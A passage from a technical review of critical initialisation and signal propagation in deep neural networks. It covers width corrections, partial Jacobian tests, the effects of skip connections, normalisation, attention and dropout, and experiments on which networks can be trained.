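One evaluates the integral numerically and sets σ = e⁻ᴵ. In all but very narrow networks, a simpler formula is accurate enough:

σw² = (2/(1+α²)) e^(C/(2N)), with C = (5 − 2α² + 5α⁴)/(1+α²)²

This is He initialisation multiplied by a factor slightly above one. For orthogonal weights, C − 2 replaces C in the exponent. Caesar obtains the same Gaussian formula for small distances, so one correction works for both the signal size and the distance between similar inputs. The next table uses the exponents of Kogler and colleagues for α = 0.1, where He initialisation gives σw² = 1.98 at every width.

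| Width | λ with He initialisation | Typical signal length after 100 layers | σw² that makes λ zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.188 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.88 |
| 16 | −0.085 | 0.0002 | 2.35 |
| 64 | −0.020 | 0.14 | 2.06 |
| 1,024 | −0.001 | 0.9 | 1.99 |

The theorem does not hold for ordinary ReLU, because all N neurons in a layer may be off at once, after which the signal stays at zero. This has probability 2⁻ᴺ per layer. At width 10, it happens in about 9 per cent of 100-layer networks, whatever the weight variance. At width 64, it practically never happens, and 2e^(5/(2N)), or 2.08, is a suitable variance.

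Setting λ to zero removes the drift but not the randomness. Kogler and colleagues prove that the spread of the logarithm of the signal's length still grows in proportion to the square root of the depth. They therefore suggest drawing a number of candidate networks proportional to the square root of the depth and keeping the one whose average output length is closest to one. In their MNIST tests, with 100 layers of 10 neurons, this selection helped only early in training.

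Selection can correct only errors that all inputs share. Caesar sent 200 pairs of similar inputs through each of 1,000 tanh networks and found that about 40 per cent of the variance in ln D was common to all pairs in a network, while the rest differed from pair to pair. If leaky ReLU networks behave similarly, a network with the right average output length can still stretch some differences between inputs and shrink others.

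### The boundary in a single network

The corrected line describes the average behaviour of ln D over many random networks. For an individual network, the boundary between order and chaos is less regular. In *Revisiting deep information propagation*, D'Inverno, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that this boundary is fractal in random networks of finite width, and that the fractal structure does not come from training or the input data.

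The random walk blurs the boundary. In a network with L layers, the average step of ln D differs from the drift by about √(b₁/(NL)). For 100 layers of 64 neurons at a bias variance of 0.05, this difference is 0.025 per layer, almost as large as the drift of 0.026 that the correction removes. A single network on the corrected line may therefore behave like a typical one on the uncorrected line, or deviate as far in the other direction. Specifying the weight variance to many decimals has no benefit at this size.

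Convolutional networks may need a different measure of size. When Tamai and colleagues simulated convolutional networks with few channels, the results fitted the scaling laws of directed percolation, a standard model of how activity spreads or dies out. This suggests that depth should be compared with the width of the input raised to a power of about 1.6 for one-dimensional inputs and 1.8 for two-dimensional ones.

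### When the correction is worth making

The correction hardly matters in a network at least ten times as wide as it is deep. The typical squared gradient falls over the whole depth by at most 15 per cent for tanh at q* = 0.57 and by about 22 per cent for ReLU, and it varies more than this between random draws of the weights.

For networks between that ratio and a depth equal to the width, the correction is worth making because it takes no extra work, but the benefit is likely to be small. In Caesar's paired runs with 32 layers of 64 neurons, it reduced training steps by about 4 per cent and left the final accuracy unchanged. It matters more for leaky ReLU networks with only a few neurons per layer, where He initialisation makes the signal vanish.

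Once the depth exceeds the width, noise is as serious as drift, and changing the variances does not remove it. Wider layers and orthogonal weights reduce both. In the 50-layer tanh network with 64 neurons per layer, uncorrected orthogonal weights would leave a median squared gradient of about 0.88, compared with 0.36 for Gaussian weights. They would also reduce the variation between networks from fivefold to less than twofold.

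## Measuring criticality in networks with skip connections, normalisation, attention or dropout

The formulas for the critical variances are for plain fully connected networks and can be wrong for other architectures. For example, fully connected theory predicts that a ReLU network with layer normalisation and no biases is critical at any weight variance. Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, tested this prediction on ResNet-110, a convolutional image classifier with skip connections. They found that the network was in the ordered phase unless the skip connections were close to full strength, probably because neighbouring pixels are correlated. Their test needs only a forward and a backward pass, with no theory of the architecture.

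### The partial Jacobian test

The test measures how strongly the pre-activations of layer ℓ respond to those of an earlier layer k. Doshi and colleagues define the averaged partial Jacobian norm as

J(k, ℓ) = E[(1/N_ℓ) Σᵢⱼ (∂hⱼˡ/∂hᵢᵏ)²]

where the expectation is over random draws of the weights and N_ℓ is the width of layer ℓ. For neighbouring layers of a wide fully connected network, J is the stretch factor χ1. Over several layers the factors multiply. (The paper's main formula for this factor contains σw² twice, but its proof has it once, which is correct.)

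Computing every derivative would take one backward pass per neuron. This is unnecessary because multiplying the transposed Jacobian by a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers gives a vector whose expected squared length is the sum of all the squared derivatives. The procedure is as follows.

1. Draw the weights, pass an input through the network and keep the pre-activations of layers k and ℓ.
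2. Draw a Gaussian vector v of the same shape as the pre-activations of layer ℓ.
3. Compute the inner product of v with those pre-activations, and backpropagate this single number to layer k.
4. Sum the squares of the resulting gradient and divide by the number of components in layer ℓ.
5. Repeat with new vectors and new weights, and average.

In a transformer, the pre-activations in these steps must include all tokens, because attention lets one token affect others. With batch normalisation, they must include the whole batch, because examples affect each other through the batch statistics.

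Doshi and colleagues recommend measuring J between the last two hidden layers, or the last two blocks if the network repeats a block. The signal has usually settled by then, so J is close to its limiting value. To map the ordered and chaotic phases, they averaged over 100 draws of networks with 50 layers of 500 neurons each.

A single draw gives too noisy an estimate of χ1 for a deep network. For one ReLU layer of 500 neurons, the standard deviation is about 11 per cent, and an error of just two per cent changes the result over 50 layers by a factor of e. Averaging around 30 draws reduces the noise to two per cent. Measuring across ten layers and taking the tenth root is more efficient, since one draw then gives the factor per layer to about three per cent. In a network about as deep as it is wide, it is better to average the logarithms of the estimates, because a few large values dominate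 the ordinary mean.

### Reading the growth with depth

The value of J for neighbouring layers identifies the phase, while its growth over many layers gives the total change in the gradients. Three patterns are common.

- **Exponential:** the logarithm of J is a straight line against depth. The network is ordered if the line falls and chaotic if it rises.
- **Power law:** the logarithm of J is a straight line against the logarithm of depth. Doshi and colleagues count this as critical, along with a constant J.
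- **Stretched exponential:** the logarithm of J is a straight line against the square root of depth. J grows faster than any power of depth but slower than an exponential.

At the strict critical points, J is in theory constant for ReLU (an exponent of 0) and falls as 1/ℓ for erf (an exponent of 1). Doshi and colleagues measured exponents of 0.004 for ReLU and 0.968 for erf in simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer.

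### Tuning the layers automatically

If J is not 1, the weights can be rescaled to correct it. *AutoInit* (2022) multiplies the weights of each block by an adjustable number and uses gradient descent on these multipliers to minimise half the sum of (ln J)² over all pairs of neighbouring blocks. The random weights stay fixed during the descent and are multiplied by the final values at the end.

Taking the logarithm makes the loss penalise shrinking and growing gradients equally. A loss of (J − 1)² would be about 9,800 for a block with J = 100 but only 0.98 for one with J = 0.01, although both are a factor of 100 away from J = 1, which preserves the gradient.

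For a plain ReLU network, a single measurement of J is enough to set the scale of the weights. PyTorch's default of σw² = 1/3 gives J = 1/6, so multiplying the weights by √6 brings J to one and σw² to 2. For most other activation functions, a change in one layer alters the signal size in all later layers, so the tuning has to continue until J settles at one in every layer.

Tuning J to 1 does not guarantee that the signal keeps its size. In a 50-layer tanh network without biases, the mean-field maps allow J = 1 in every layer, with weight variances that fall with depth. The signal size then decays from 1 to about 0.14. This decay is harmless at that depth, but measuring J alone would not reveal it.

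### Two checks from the forward pass

The first quick check is to plot the signal size at each layer against depth. The second is to measure the cosine similarity of several pairs of inputs at each layer. Some pairs should be very similar and others dissimilar, because the two kinds reveal different faults. Both checks take a few lines of code and need no gradients.

The next table lists the symptoms of common faults.

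| Fault | Signal size | Cosine similarity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights too small, tanh | Small or vanishing | All pairs approach 1 | Falls exponentially |
| Weights too large, tanh | Steady, with many saturated neurons | Similar pairs separate, and all pairs approach one value below 1 | Grows exponentially |
| Weights too large, ReLU | Grows exponentially | Same slow rise as at σw² = 2 | Grows exponentially |
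| Inputs not standardised | Far off in the first layers, then normal | Changes abruptly in the first layers | Abnormal only in the first layers |
| Too much curvature for the depth | Steady | Dissimilar pairs draw together, similar ones hardly change | Constant |
| Layers too narrow | Differs between draws | Differs between draws | Median well below mean |
| Batch normalisation without skips | Steady | All pairs approach one value | Grows exponentially at any σw² |

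A Jacobian test of the last two layers misses two of these faults, unstandardised inputs and too much curvature.

### Skip connections

A skip connection adds μ times a layer's input to its output, where μ is the strength of the connection. The random weights make the two parts uncorrelated on average, so their squares add:

q → σw² E[φ²] + σb² + μ²q and χ1 = σw² E[φ'²] + μ²

For ReLU, χ1 is σw²/2 + μ², where μ is the strength of the skip connection, so the critical weight variance falls to 2(1 − μ²). When μ = 1, only σw² = 0 is critical. Skip connections therefore do not prevent exponential growth by themselves. With He initialisation and μ = 1, the squared gradient doubles in every layer.

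With saturating activation functions, gradients grow more slowly than exponentially with depth. The skip connections make the signal grow in proportion to depth, which pushes more neurons onto the flat parts of φ, so each branch passes on less gradient. For erf at μ = 1, Doshi and colleagues find that χ1 approaches one from above as 1 + a/√ℓ, with a = 2σw²/(π√(σw² + σb²)). The product of these factors grows as e^(2a√ℓ), a stretched exponential. This quantifies the observation in *Mean Field Residual Networks* that tanh networks with skip connections hover over the edge of chaos.

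Scaling each of the L branches by 1/√L fixes both cases. Each layer of a ReLU network then multiplies the squared gradient and the signal size by 1 + σw²/(2L), so neither grows by more than a factor of e^(σw²/2) across all L layers. Singh and Singh cite a proof by Zhang and colleagues that scaling the branches by any larger power of L makes the forward signal unbounded, and a result by Marion and colleagues that other exponents lead either to explosion or to an identity map. With 100 layers and He initialisation, a branch factor of L^(−1/4) increases both quantities 14,000-fold, while a factor of 1/L increases them by one per cent and leaves the network almost an identity map.

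### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values for one input and divides by their standard deviation. Applied to the pre-activations, before the nonlinearity, it fixes the size of what enters φ at one. Without skip connections, the stretch factor becomes

χ1 = σw² E[φ'(z)²] / (σw² E[φ(z)²] + σb²)

Only the ratio of bias variance to weight variance matters here. For tanh, the critical line is σb² = 0.070 σw², which passes through the plain network's critical point for q* = 1. Without biases, χ1 does not depend on the weight variance. It is 1 for ReLU and 1.18 for tanh, so the squared gradient in a tanh network grows about 3,600-fold over 50 layers.

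The position of the normalisation affects χ1. When placed after the nonlinearity, normalisation subtracts the positive mean of ReLU's outputs, which accounts for 1/π of their mean square. It then divides by the standard deviation, which is smaller than the root mean square, so what remains is amplified more and χ1 becomes π/(π − 1), or about 1.47, when there are no biases.

Normalising the pre-activations at the start of each branch, combined with full-strength skip connections, gives a power law for any σw and σb. Each branch adds a constant amount B = σw² E[φ(z)²] + σb² to the signal size of the skip path, so q is about Bℓ at layer ℓ. The normalisation divides the branch's squared gradient by q, which leaves

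χ1 ≈ 1 + (A/B)/ℓ, with A = σw² E[φ'(z)²]

and J grows as ℓ^(A/B). Without biases, σw² cancels from the exponent, because larger weights enlarge the branch and the skip path equally. The exponent is then 1 for ReLU and 1.23 for erf, for which Doshi and colleagues measured 1.22.

Doshi and colleagues call such networks critical everywhere. Their measurements on ResNet-110 and on MLP-Mixer, an image model built from fully connected layers, agreed with this when the skip connections had full strength. When normalisation comes after the nonlinearity, the same calculation still gives a power law for ReLU, with exponent 1.47, but only a stretched exponential for tanh.

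### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation subtracts, for each neuron, the mean over a batch of inputs and divides by the standard deviation over the batch. The biases drop out because they are the same for every input, and σw² cancels. For a large batch of unrelated inputs, the stretch factor without skip connections is

χ1 = E[φ'(z)²] / Var φ(z)

By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, the variance of φ(z) is at most E[φ'(z)²], and the two are equal only when φ is linear. Every nonlinear network of this kind is therefore chaotic, whatever initialisation variances are chosen. For ReLU, E[φ'(z)²] is 1.47 times the variance of φ(z) at each layer. Full-strength skip connections restore a power law, as they do with layer normalisation.

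The next table compares how much the squared gradient grows over 50 layers, calculated from the mean-field maps with σw² = 2 and no biases. Networks without skips start at the signal size they settle to, and those with skips start at a signal size of two.

| Network | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 150 |
| Layer normalisation of pre-activations | 1 | 3,600 |
| Batch normalisation | 2 × 10⁸ | 3,600 |
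| Full-strength skips | 10¹⁵ | 13,000 |
| Skips, branches scaled by 1/√L | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Full-strength skips and layer normalisation | 26 | 34 |

### Attention and rank collapse

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, each represented by a vector. Its attention layers use two weight matrices, called query and key, to compute a score between each token and every other token. A softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that sum to one. The token's output is the weighted average of all the token vectors, multiplied by a third matrix, called value. The most important cosine similarity here is between tokens in the same sequence.

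If the initial attention scores are small, the attention weights are nearly equal, and every token receives almost the same average. The tokens then become alike, which researchers call rank collapse because the matrix of token vectors approaches rank one. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (*Signal Propagation in Transformers*, 2022) showed that the gradients of the query and key matrices then vanish, because changing the attention weights does not change the average of identical tokens.

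Larger scores lead to a different failure. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, calculated where the transition lies for very long sequences, using a model from the physics of disordered systems. For T normalised tokens with average cosine similarity c, it occurs when the standard deviation of the scores is

√(2 ln T / (1 − c))

Above this threshold, each token attends to only a few others, determined by the random weights. This concentration, called entropy collapse, makes training unstable. Skip connections can compensate for rank collapse but not for entropy collapse, so the scores should start below the threshold.

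For 1,024 unrelated tokens, the threshold is a score standard deviation of 3.7. At finite sequence length the change is gradual and begins at about half that value. Query and key weights with variance 1/d, where d is the length of the token vectors, give scores with a standard deviation of one, which is safely below the point where the change begins.

The remaining task is to keep the tokens distinct. Suppose the attention layer averages all tokens equally, with value weights of variance σv²/d, and the skip connection has strength α. If the network normalises the sum, Giorlandino and Goldt's update rules give

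1 − c → (1 − c) α² / (α² + σv² c)

With α = σv = 1, nearly identical tokens lose half of their difference in every attention layer. Limiting the total loss over L layers to a factor of about e requires α² to be at least about L σv². This again means scaling the attention branch by about 1/√L or less relative to the skip path. Giorlandino and Goldt combine this rule with those for the fully connected layers and iterate block by block to find the weakest usable skip connection at a given depth. Their 60-layer test models failed to train when initialised in either collapsed regime.

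This arrangement, called post-norm, rescales the skip path at every layer. A pre-norm transformer normalises only at the start of each branch. Attention then adds the same average to every token, so the part they share grows while their differences stay the same. The tokens still become more alike, but roughly as a power of depth, which explains why Giorlandino and Goldt predict a much later collapse. Doshi and colleagues measured a 24-block vision transformer and found that the pre-norm version was critical at any σw with full-strength skips, while the post-norm version was always ordered.

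Longer contexts make the problem worse. *Mind the Gap* (2024) traces this to the largest eigenvalue of the attention matrix, which is always one and belongs to the direction in which all tokens are equal. The other eigenvalues of a random attention matrix shrink as the context grows, so a single layer can nearly erase the differences between tokens. The paper proposes removing that direction from the attention matrix. Giorlandino and Goldt study a similar change, subtracting the mean of the value vectors over the sequence, and predict that it prevents collapse in both pre-norm and post-norm networks.

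Most of these calculations assume that each token can attend to the whole sequence. In language models that generate text, a token attends only to earlier ones. Giorlandino and Goldt expect late tokens to collapse in such models while the earliest ones, which average over little context, stay distinct.

### What current transformers use instead

Common transformer initialisations are not tuned to exact criticality. In *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, Alekseev (2026) examined a standard vision transformer whose weights are drawn with a standard deviation of 0.02. At its width of 768, that corresponds to σw² = 0.31, which would put a plain tanh network deep in the ordered phase. At width 4,096, the same standard deviation would give σw² = 1.6. Pre-norm blocks with full-strength skips tolerate this range.

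Alekseev extended the Jacobian test to such models. Attention enlarges the skip path but contributes little to the squared gradient, so it lowers the exponent of the power law to

(σ_M²/2) / (σ_M²/2 + σ_A²)

where σ_M² is the product of the two weight variances in the fully connected part and σ_A² is the product of the value and output variances in the attention part. For the standard initialisation the exponent is about 0.67, so over 128 blocks the squared gradient grows about 25-fold. On photographs, the predictions for the middle and deep blocks were typically within a factor of 1.25 of measurements.

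Some recent transformers replace layer normalisation with a tanh-like function of each component, which takes less compute because it needs no averages. Alekseev shows that growth then becomes a stretched exponential. With the function erf(h) and the same weights, the leading term gives nearly 300-fold growth over 128 blocks. Using erf(αh) with a smaller α reduces the growth, but deeper networks need an even smaller α, and in Alekseev's runs a very small α slowed training.

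Many current transformers also normalise the queries and keys, according to *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026). This fixes the size of the scores regardless of the initial query and key weights, which protects against entropy collapse at the start. The paper notes that normalisation controls only the scale of the Jacobian, not how unevenly it stretches different directions. The partial Jacobian norm does not measure this unevenness either, because it averages over all directions.

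*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which the attention scores grow with the logarithm of the context length. The tokens merge if the scores grow too slowly, but if they grow too fast, each token attends only to itself and attention no longer mixes information. Adding a skip connection does not move the transition between these two regimes, so a network designer has to set the scores separately from the residual branches.

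Depth scaling remains the main alternative to normalisation. Noci and colleagues prevent rank collapse with residual branches that shrink with depth, and *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) does so in language models by multiplying each block's output by 1/√N, where N is the number of layers. *Homogenized Transformers* (2026) reviews a more exact rule, which sets the initial scales to satisfy the critical conditions for both token similarity and gradients. The evidence in these papers comes mostly from small or medium-sized models, so it does not establish which rule works best for the largest language models.

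### Dropout

Dropout sets each activation to zero with probability p during training and divides the rest by 1 − p. This keeps the mean of every pre-activation but multiplies the weights' contribution to the signal size by 1/(1 − p). Squared gradients grow by the same factor in each layer. At p = 0.1, squared gradients in a ReLU network with He initialisation therefore grow by a factor of about 190 over 50 layers. Reducing σw² from 2 to 2(1 − p), which is 1.8 here, removes this growth.

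Changing the weight variance cannot remove the second effect. If the same input passes through the network twice with independent dropout masks, different neurons are missing each time, so the two signals differ. Fernandez Sarmiento (2026) calculates in *Dropout Universality* that the correlation map then takes a correlation of one to 1 − h rather than back to one, where h is about p times the share of the signal that comes from the weights. Every pair of inputs, even identical ones, therefore approaches a correlation below one.

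On the critical line of a smooth activation function, the loss from compression, κε², balances the noise h when ε = √(h/κ). Small deviations from this value fade over a depth scale of about 1/(2√(κh)) layers. For an activation function with a kink, the loss is sε^(3/2) instead, and the depth scale is proportional to h^(−1/3). Noise therefore makes the depth scale finite even at the edge of chaos.

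Even slight dropout greatly shortens the depth scale. At a dropout rate of p = 0.01, it is about 13 layers for tanh at q* = 0.57 and about six for ReLU. Reducing p a hundredfold lengthens the depth scale tenfold for tanh but less than fivefold for ReLU. For tanh, a smaller q* also lengthens it by reducing κ, to about 24 layers at q* = 0.22.

These limits apply to independent masks. Two inputs that share a mask lose the same neurons, so identical inputs stay identical. A test of the weights should therefore run with dropout off or with one shared mask. A second test with independent masks can then measure the effect of dropout.

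Dropout noise also complicates the similarity check in transformers, because independent masks would make even identical tokens differ. *Transformers Get Stable* reports that dropout prevents rank collapse, since the similarity between tokens settles below one, but this does not show that the original differences between the tokens have survived.

Under Fernandez Sarmiento's approximation, concentrating a fixed average p in a few layers gives a longer depth scale than spreading it evenly, because the decay rate grows only as the square root of h for smooth activation functions and as the cube root for those with a kink. Doubling p in half of the layers and removing dropout from the rest lengthens the depth scale by a factor of about 1.4 for smooth functions and 1.6 for kinked ones. The formula does not determine which half should have dropout. Fernandez Sarmiento chooses the layers near the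 input, on the heuristic argument that an early mask disturbs more of the network. This placement also gave the lowest test loss when a block of dropout was moved through a six-layer network.

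## Whether critical initialisation makes deep networks trainable

A network that preserves small distances before training does not necessarily learn well. Schoenholz and colleagues proposed the testable hypothesis that gradient descent can train a random network only if differences between inputs reach the last layer and gradients that still reflect those differences reach the first. The depth scale ξ sets how far through the network both the differences and the gradients can travel.

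In the ordered phase, the depth scale ξ is −1/ln χ1, the number of layers over which a small squared difference falls to 37 per cent of its initial value. At χ1 = 0.95, ξ is 19.5 layers, and after 117 layers, or six depth scales, 0.25 per cent of the difference remains. In the chaotic phase, small differences grow, and ξ measures how quickly all pairs of inputs approach their common final correlation. On the critical line, ξ is infinite.

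### Six depth scales

To test the hypothesis, Schoenholz and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They varied the weight variance from 1 to 4 and kept the bias variance at 0.05. They chose learning rates by a grid search between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻². For stochastic gradient descent, they used 10⁻³ up to about 200 layers and 10⁻⁴ for deeper networks. For RMSProp, an adaptive optimiser, they used 10⁻⁵.

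Training succeeded up to a depth of about 6ξ. Networks within this limit fitted the training data completely and reached test accuracies of 98 per cent on MNIST and 55 per cent on CIFAR-10. The limit was about the same for both data sets, both optimisers, and training runs of a few hundred to about 14,000 steps. Networks closer to the critical line also learned faster.

For tanh, the mean-field maps relate this limit to the weight variance. At σw² = 1 and σb² = 0.05, χ1 is 0.76 and the limit is about 22 layers. Raising σw² to 1.54 increases the limit to 117 layers. A 300-layer network needs a ξ of at least 50, which requires a weight variance between about 1.67 and 1.86, around the critical value of 1.761. A ten-layer network needs a ξ of only 1.7, which any χ1 between 0.55 and 1 provides. Shallow networks therefore tolerate a poor initialisation, but not every library default is good enough.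 PyTorch's default gives a tanh network a χ1 of 1/3 and a limit of five or six layers.

The number six comes from the experiments, and Schoenholz and colleagues did not explain it. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) objects more broadly that this literature treats "signal propagation" as the key to training without defining it. That is a fair criticism of the phrase, which suggests that a signal either arrives or does not. It applies less to the depth scale, which has an exact definition and predicted the trainable region in these experiments.

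On the critical line, though, correlations survive and gradients keep their size, and either could be the cause of successful training. Dropout separates the two, because near the critical line it leaves the size of the gradients stable while its independent masks destroy the correlations between inputs. When Schoenholz and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with dropout, a rate of one per cent was enough to limit the trainable depth to about 100 layers, so stable gradients were not sufficient for training deeper networks. The depth scale for correlations is about 13 layers at this dropout rate and bias variance, and six times that is 78. The depth scale also predicted the trainable region at rates of two and six per cent.

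A calculation of the covariance between two inputs' gradients supports the same conclusion. On the backward pass, this covariance decays over the same depth scale ξ as the inputs' correlation does on the forward pass. In a network much deeper than ξ, similar training examples no longer produce consistent gradients in the early layers, even if each gradient has a reasonable size.

### Networks far from the line

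The 200-layer networks of Hayou and colleagues reached 94 to 98 per cent accuracy on MNIST from critical initialisations. With the weight and bias variances both set to one, which is in the ordered phase, ReLU, ELU and tanh networks were all still at 10 per cent after 100 passes through the data. They also stayed at 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, where the critical networks all reached more than 35 per cent.

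This is a weak test of the critical line because the alternative initialisation is far from it. At that setting χ1 is about 0.4 for tanh and exactly 0.5 for ReLU, so six depth scales are only seven to nine layers, and a 200-layer network could not have trained. The comparison shows that a bad enough initialisation prevents learning altogether, but it doesn't show how much a small error harms training, and it includes no chaotic network.

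Hayou and colleagues also added batch normalisation after every layer of the critically initialised networks. Accuracy on MNIST hardly changed for ReLU, but fell from 98 to 93 per cent for ELU and from 97 to 11 per cent for tanh. They attribute the harm to batch normalisation's scale and shift parameters, which change during training. Exploding gradients do not explain the difference between tanh and ReLU either, because the mean-field calculation for batch normalisation predicts more growth for ReLU, whose accuracy held up. Over 200 layers, it predicts that squared gradients grow by a factor of about 10¹⁴ for tanh and about 10³³ for ReLU.

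### Ten thousand convolutional layers

The deepest examples are convolutional networks. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, removed skip connections, normalisation and even learning-rate decay, leaving only the initialisation to make the networks trainable. Their tanh networks began with three convolutions that shrank the image to 7 × 7 or 8 × 8 positions. These were followed by up to 10,000 more convolutions, each with 128 channels in the deeper networks, then an average over positions and a linear output layer.

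The depth-scale experiment was repeated on MNIST with convolutional networks of 10 to 600 layers, weight variances up to 4 and a bias variance of 0.00002. The trainable region again followed 6ξ closely, in runs of up to 100,000 steps. Convolutional networks have the same critical line as the fully connected networks for which the theory was first derived, and this result supports applying the theory to both.

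With delta-orthogonal weights on the critical line, networks of 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 layers trained in about the same number of passes through the data. At 10,000 layers, test accuracy was 99 per cent on MNIST and 82 per cent on CIFAR-10. The network shrank the images early to save computing time, which partly explains the lower accuracy on CIFAR-10. A 50-layer network without this shrinking reached 89.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, about the best that Xiao and colleagues could find for any tanh network.

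The critical variances alone were not enough to make very deep networks train well. At 4,000 layers on MNIST, a network with Gaussian weights was still below 60 per cent accuracy after 90,000 steps, or about 60 passes through the data. An orthogonal network with the same weight variance reached 95 per cent after 10,000 steps. Both networks satisfied χ1 = 1, but at this depth the Gaussian network greatly stretches some directions and shrinks others almost to zero. Pennington and colleagues had reported similar gains for fully connected networks, which learned orders of magnitude faster with dynamical isometry than without it.

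A network that trains successfully can still predict poorly. A convolutional kernel covers neighbouring positions in the image, and its weights are usually all given the same variance. Over many layers, this averages away the spatial structure of the correlations. With orthogonal kernels of this kind, networks with dozens to thousands of layers fitted the CIFAR-10 training set completely, but their test accuracy fell with depth, to about 70 per cent at 2,048 layers. The deepest network did little better than a fully connected one.

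Xiao and colleagues tested whether the averaging was responsible by comparing five critical Gaussian initialisations, ranging from equal variance across the kernel to all the variance at its centre. From about 35 layers on, test accuracy fell faster with depth the more evenly the variance was spread. For convolutional networks, then, χ1 = 1 does not determine which parts of an image's structure survive.

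### Different rules at the same depth and width

Caesar compared the rules that practitioners use. The networks had 64 neurons per layer and were trained on MNIST for two passes through the data, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum and no normalisation or skip connections. Caesar chose one of three learning rates for each rule and depth in a pilot, then trained 100 independent networks per rule. The next table gives the results for tanh.

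| Initialisation | Accuracy, 32 layers | Steps to 85%, 32 layers | Accuracy, 96 layers | Networks of 100 reaching 85%, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default | 11.4% | never | 11.4% | 0 |
| He | 93.9% | 234 | 56.7% | 0 |
| LeCun | 94.4% | 257 | 71.3% | 10 |
| Critical line, q* chosen for the depth | 95.1% | 164 | 89.3% | 88 |
| The same, corrected for width | 95.2% | 159 | 90.3% | 91 |
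| Orthogonal, σw² = 1 | 95.4% | 168 | 94.3% | 100 |
| Orthogonal, critical line | 95.8% | 96 | 95.5% | 100 |

The accuracies are for test images, while the 85 per cent is training accuracy. At 32 layers, every rule that allowed the network to train at all came within two percentage points of the best, and the choice of rule affected speed more than accuracy. At 96 layers, the differences are large, but not all of them are due to criticality.

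For tanh, LeCun's rule has variances (1, 0), the end point of the critical line, so the gap between 71 and 89 per cent is between two critical initialisations. They differ in steady signal size and in the scale of the first layer. LeCun's signal fades with depth in theory, and at a width of 64 the typical signal shrinks by a further factor of 4.5 over 96 layers. Only the rows for PyTorch's rule, deep in the ordered phase, and He's, in the chaotic phase, test the effect of leaving the line.

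The depth scale alone does not explain these results. It correctly predicts that PyTorch's default fails at both depths. But ξ is infinite for LeCun's rule, and six depth scales are about 130 layers for He's rule, so both should have trained at 96 layers. These networks are one and a half times as deep as they are wide, which is outside the range where infinite-width theory describes a typical network. They were also trained for only two passes through the data, which puts networks that learn slowly at a disadvantage.

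The width correction accounts for little of the improvement. At 96 layers it adds 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. In narrower networks, with 32 neurons per layer and 96 layers, the corrected initialisation reached 66 per cent, the uncorrected one 68 per cent and LeCun's rule 31 per cent. Orthogonal weights helped far more, reaching 94.3 per cent in networks with 64 neurons per layer at σw² = 1, without any tuning for depth or width. Removing the randomness that Gaussian matrices add at each layer evidently matters more here than compensating for the average shrinkage.

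ReLU networks show a similar pattern. He initialisation, which is critical for ReLU, gave 91 per cent at 32 layers and 49 per cent at 96. A leaky ReLU with its slope chosen for the depth gave 94 and 92.5 per cent at the same depths. The 92.5 per cent figure excludes 21 networks that diverged. A fairer figure is 91.1 per cent, the average of all 100 networks at a third of that learning rate.

A practitioner could also find a good initialisation by trial and error. On Fashion-MNIST, Caesar tuned the overall scale of the weights for each standard rule. In twelve comparisons, the calculated initialisation beat the best tuned scale eight times and tied within the error four times. For tanh, the search settled on a weight variance of about 1.31, which is where the width-corrected line meets the zero-bias axis at this width. Tuning the overall scale could not produce the smaller first layer, which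 improved results by up to two percentage points at 96 layers. The theory avoids the need for this search, but much of its advantage over the usual settings disappears after tuning.

### Trainable does not mean better

Even the successful networks in these tests gain little from their depth. A classifier with no hidden layers gets about 92 per cent of the MNIST test images right, more than the best 96-layer tanh network with Gaussian weights in the table. MNIST is useful for detecting whether a deep network learns at all, but it provides almost no evidence about whether one is worth using.

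Earlier work had already separated the question of whether very deep networks can be trained from whether depth improves their results. *Random Walk Initialization for Training Very Deep Feedforward Networks* (2014) describes training a 1,000-layer network on MNIST "mostly as a stunt". In its main comparisons, which varied depth while holding the number of parameters fixed, depth did not reduce the training error on any task. On TIMIT, a set of speech recordings, 16 layers gave the lowest error, with 32 essentially tied.

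Xiao and colleagues likewise found that the accuracy of plain convolutional networks stopped improving with depth after tens or hundreds of layers. They infer that skip connections and batch normalisation probably make a network better at its task as well as easier to train. If so, initialisation alone cannot fully replace them, even if it makes a network just as easy to train.

### ImageNet without skip connections or normalisation

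Larger experiments suggest that controlling the initial geometry helps, but they don't show that setting χ1 = 1 is enough. In 2021 Martens and colleagues introduced Deep Kernel Shaping, which sets the initial weights and also transforms the activation functions to give the whole network's correlation map a chosen shape. With this method, stochastic gradient descent trained residual networks without normalisation on ImageNet about as fast as standard ones. When the skip connections were also removed, matching that speed required K-FAC, an optimiser that rescales its steps in different directions using an approximation of the loss's curvature.

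The method deliberately leaves the critical line slightly. It keeps uncorrelated inputs uncorrelated, so the correlation map of the whole network takes 0 to 0 as well as 1 to 1. The map bends upwards between these points, so its slope at 1 must exceed 1 unless it is a straight line. Martens and colleagues set that slope to 1.5 for the whole network. Spread evenly over 50 layers, this is a stretch factor of 1.008 per layer, which is harmless at that depth.

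Zhang and colleagues developed their depth-dependent leaky slopes in 2022 partly because networks shaped by an earlier method overfitted ImageNet more than residual networks did. Their own plain networks nearly matched the validation accuracy of residual networks of the same size when trained with K-FAC, but fell further behind with stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary ReLU networks initialised at the critical point did worse, and with stochastic gradient descent they lost accuracy as they got deeper.

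All these initialisations keep gradients from vanishing or exploding, but they differ in how much they compress the similarities between inputs over the whole depth. The optimiser also matters, because an initial geometry that is good on average still leaves some directions much slower to learn than others.

### What the tangent kernel adds

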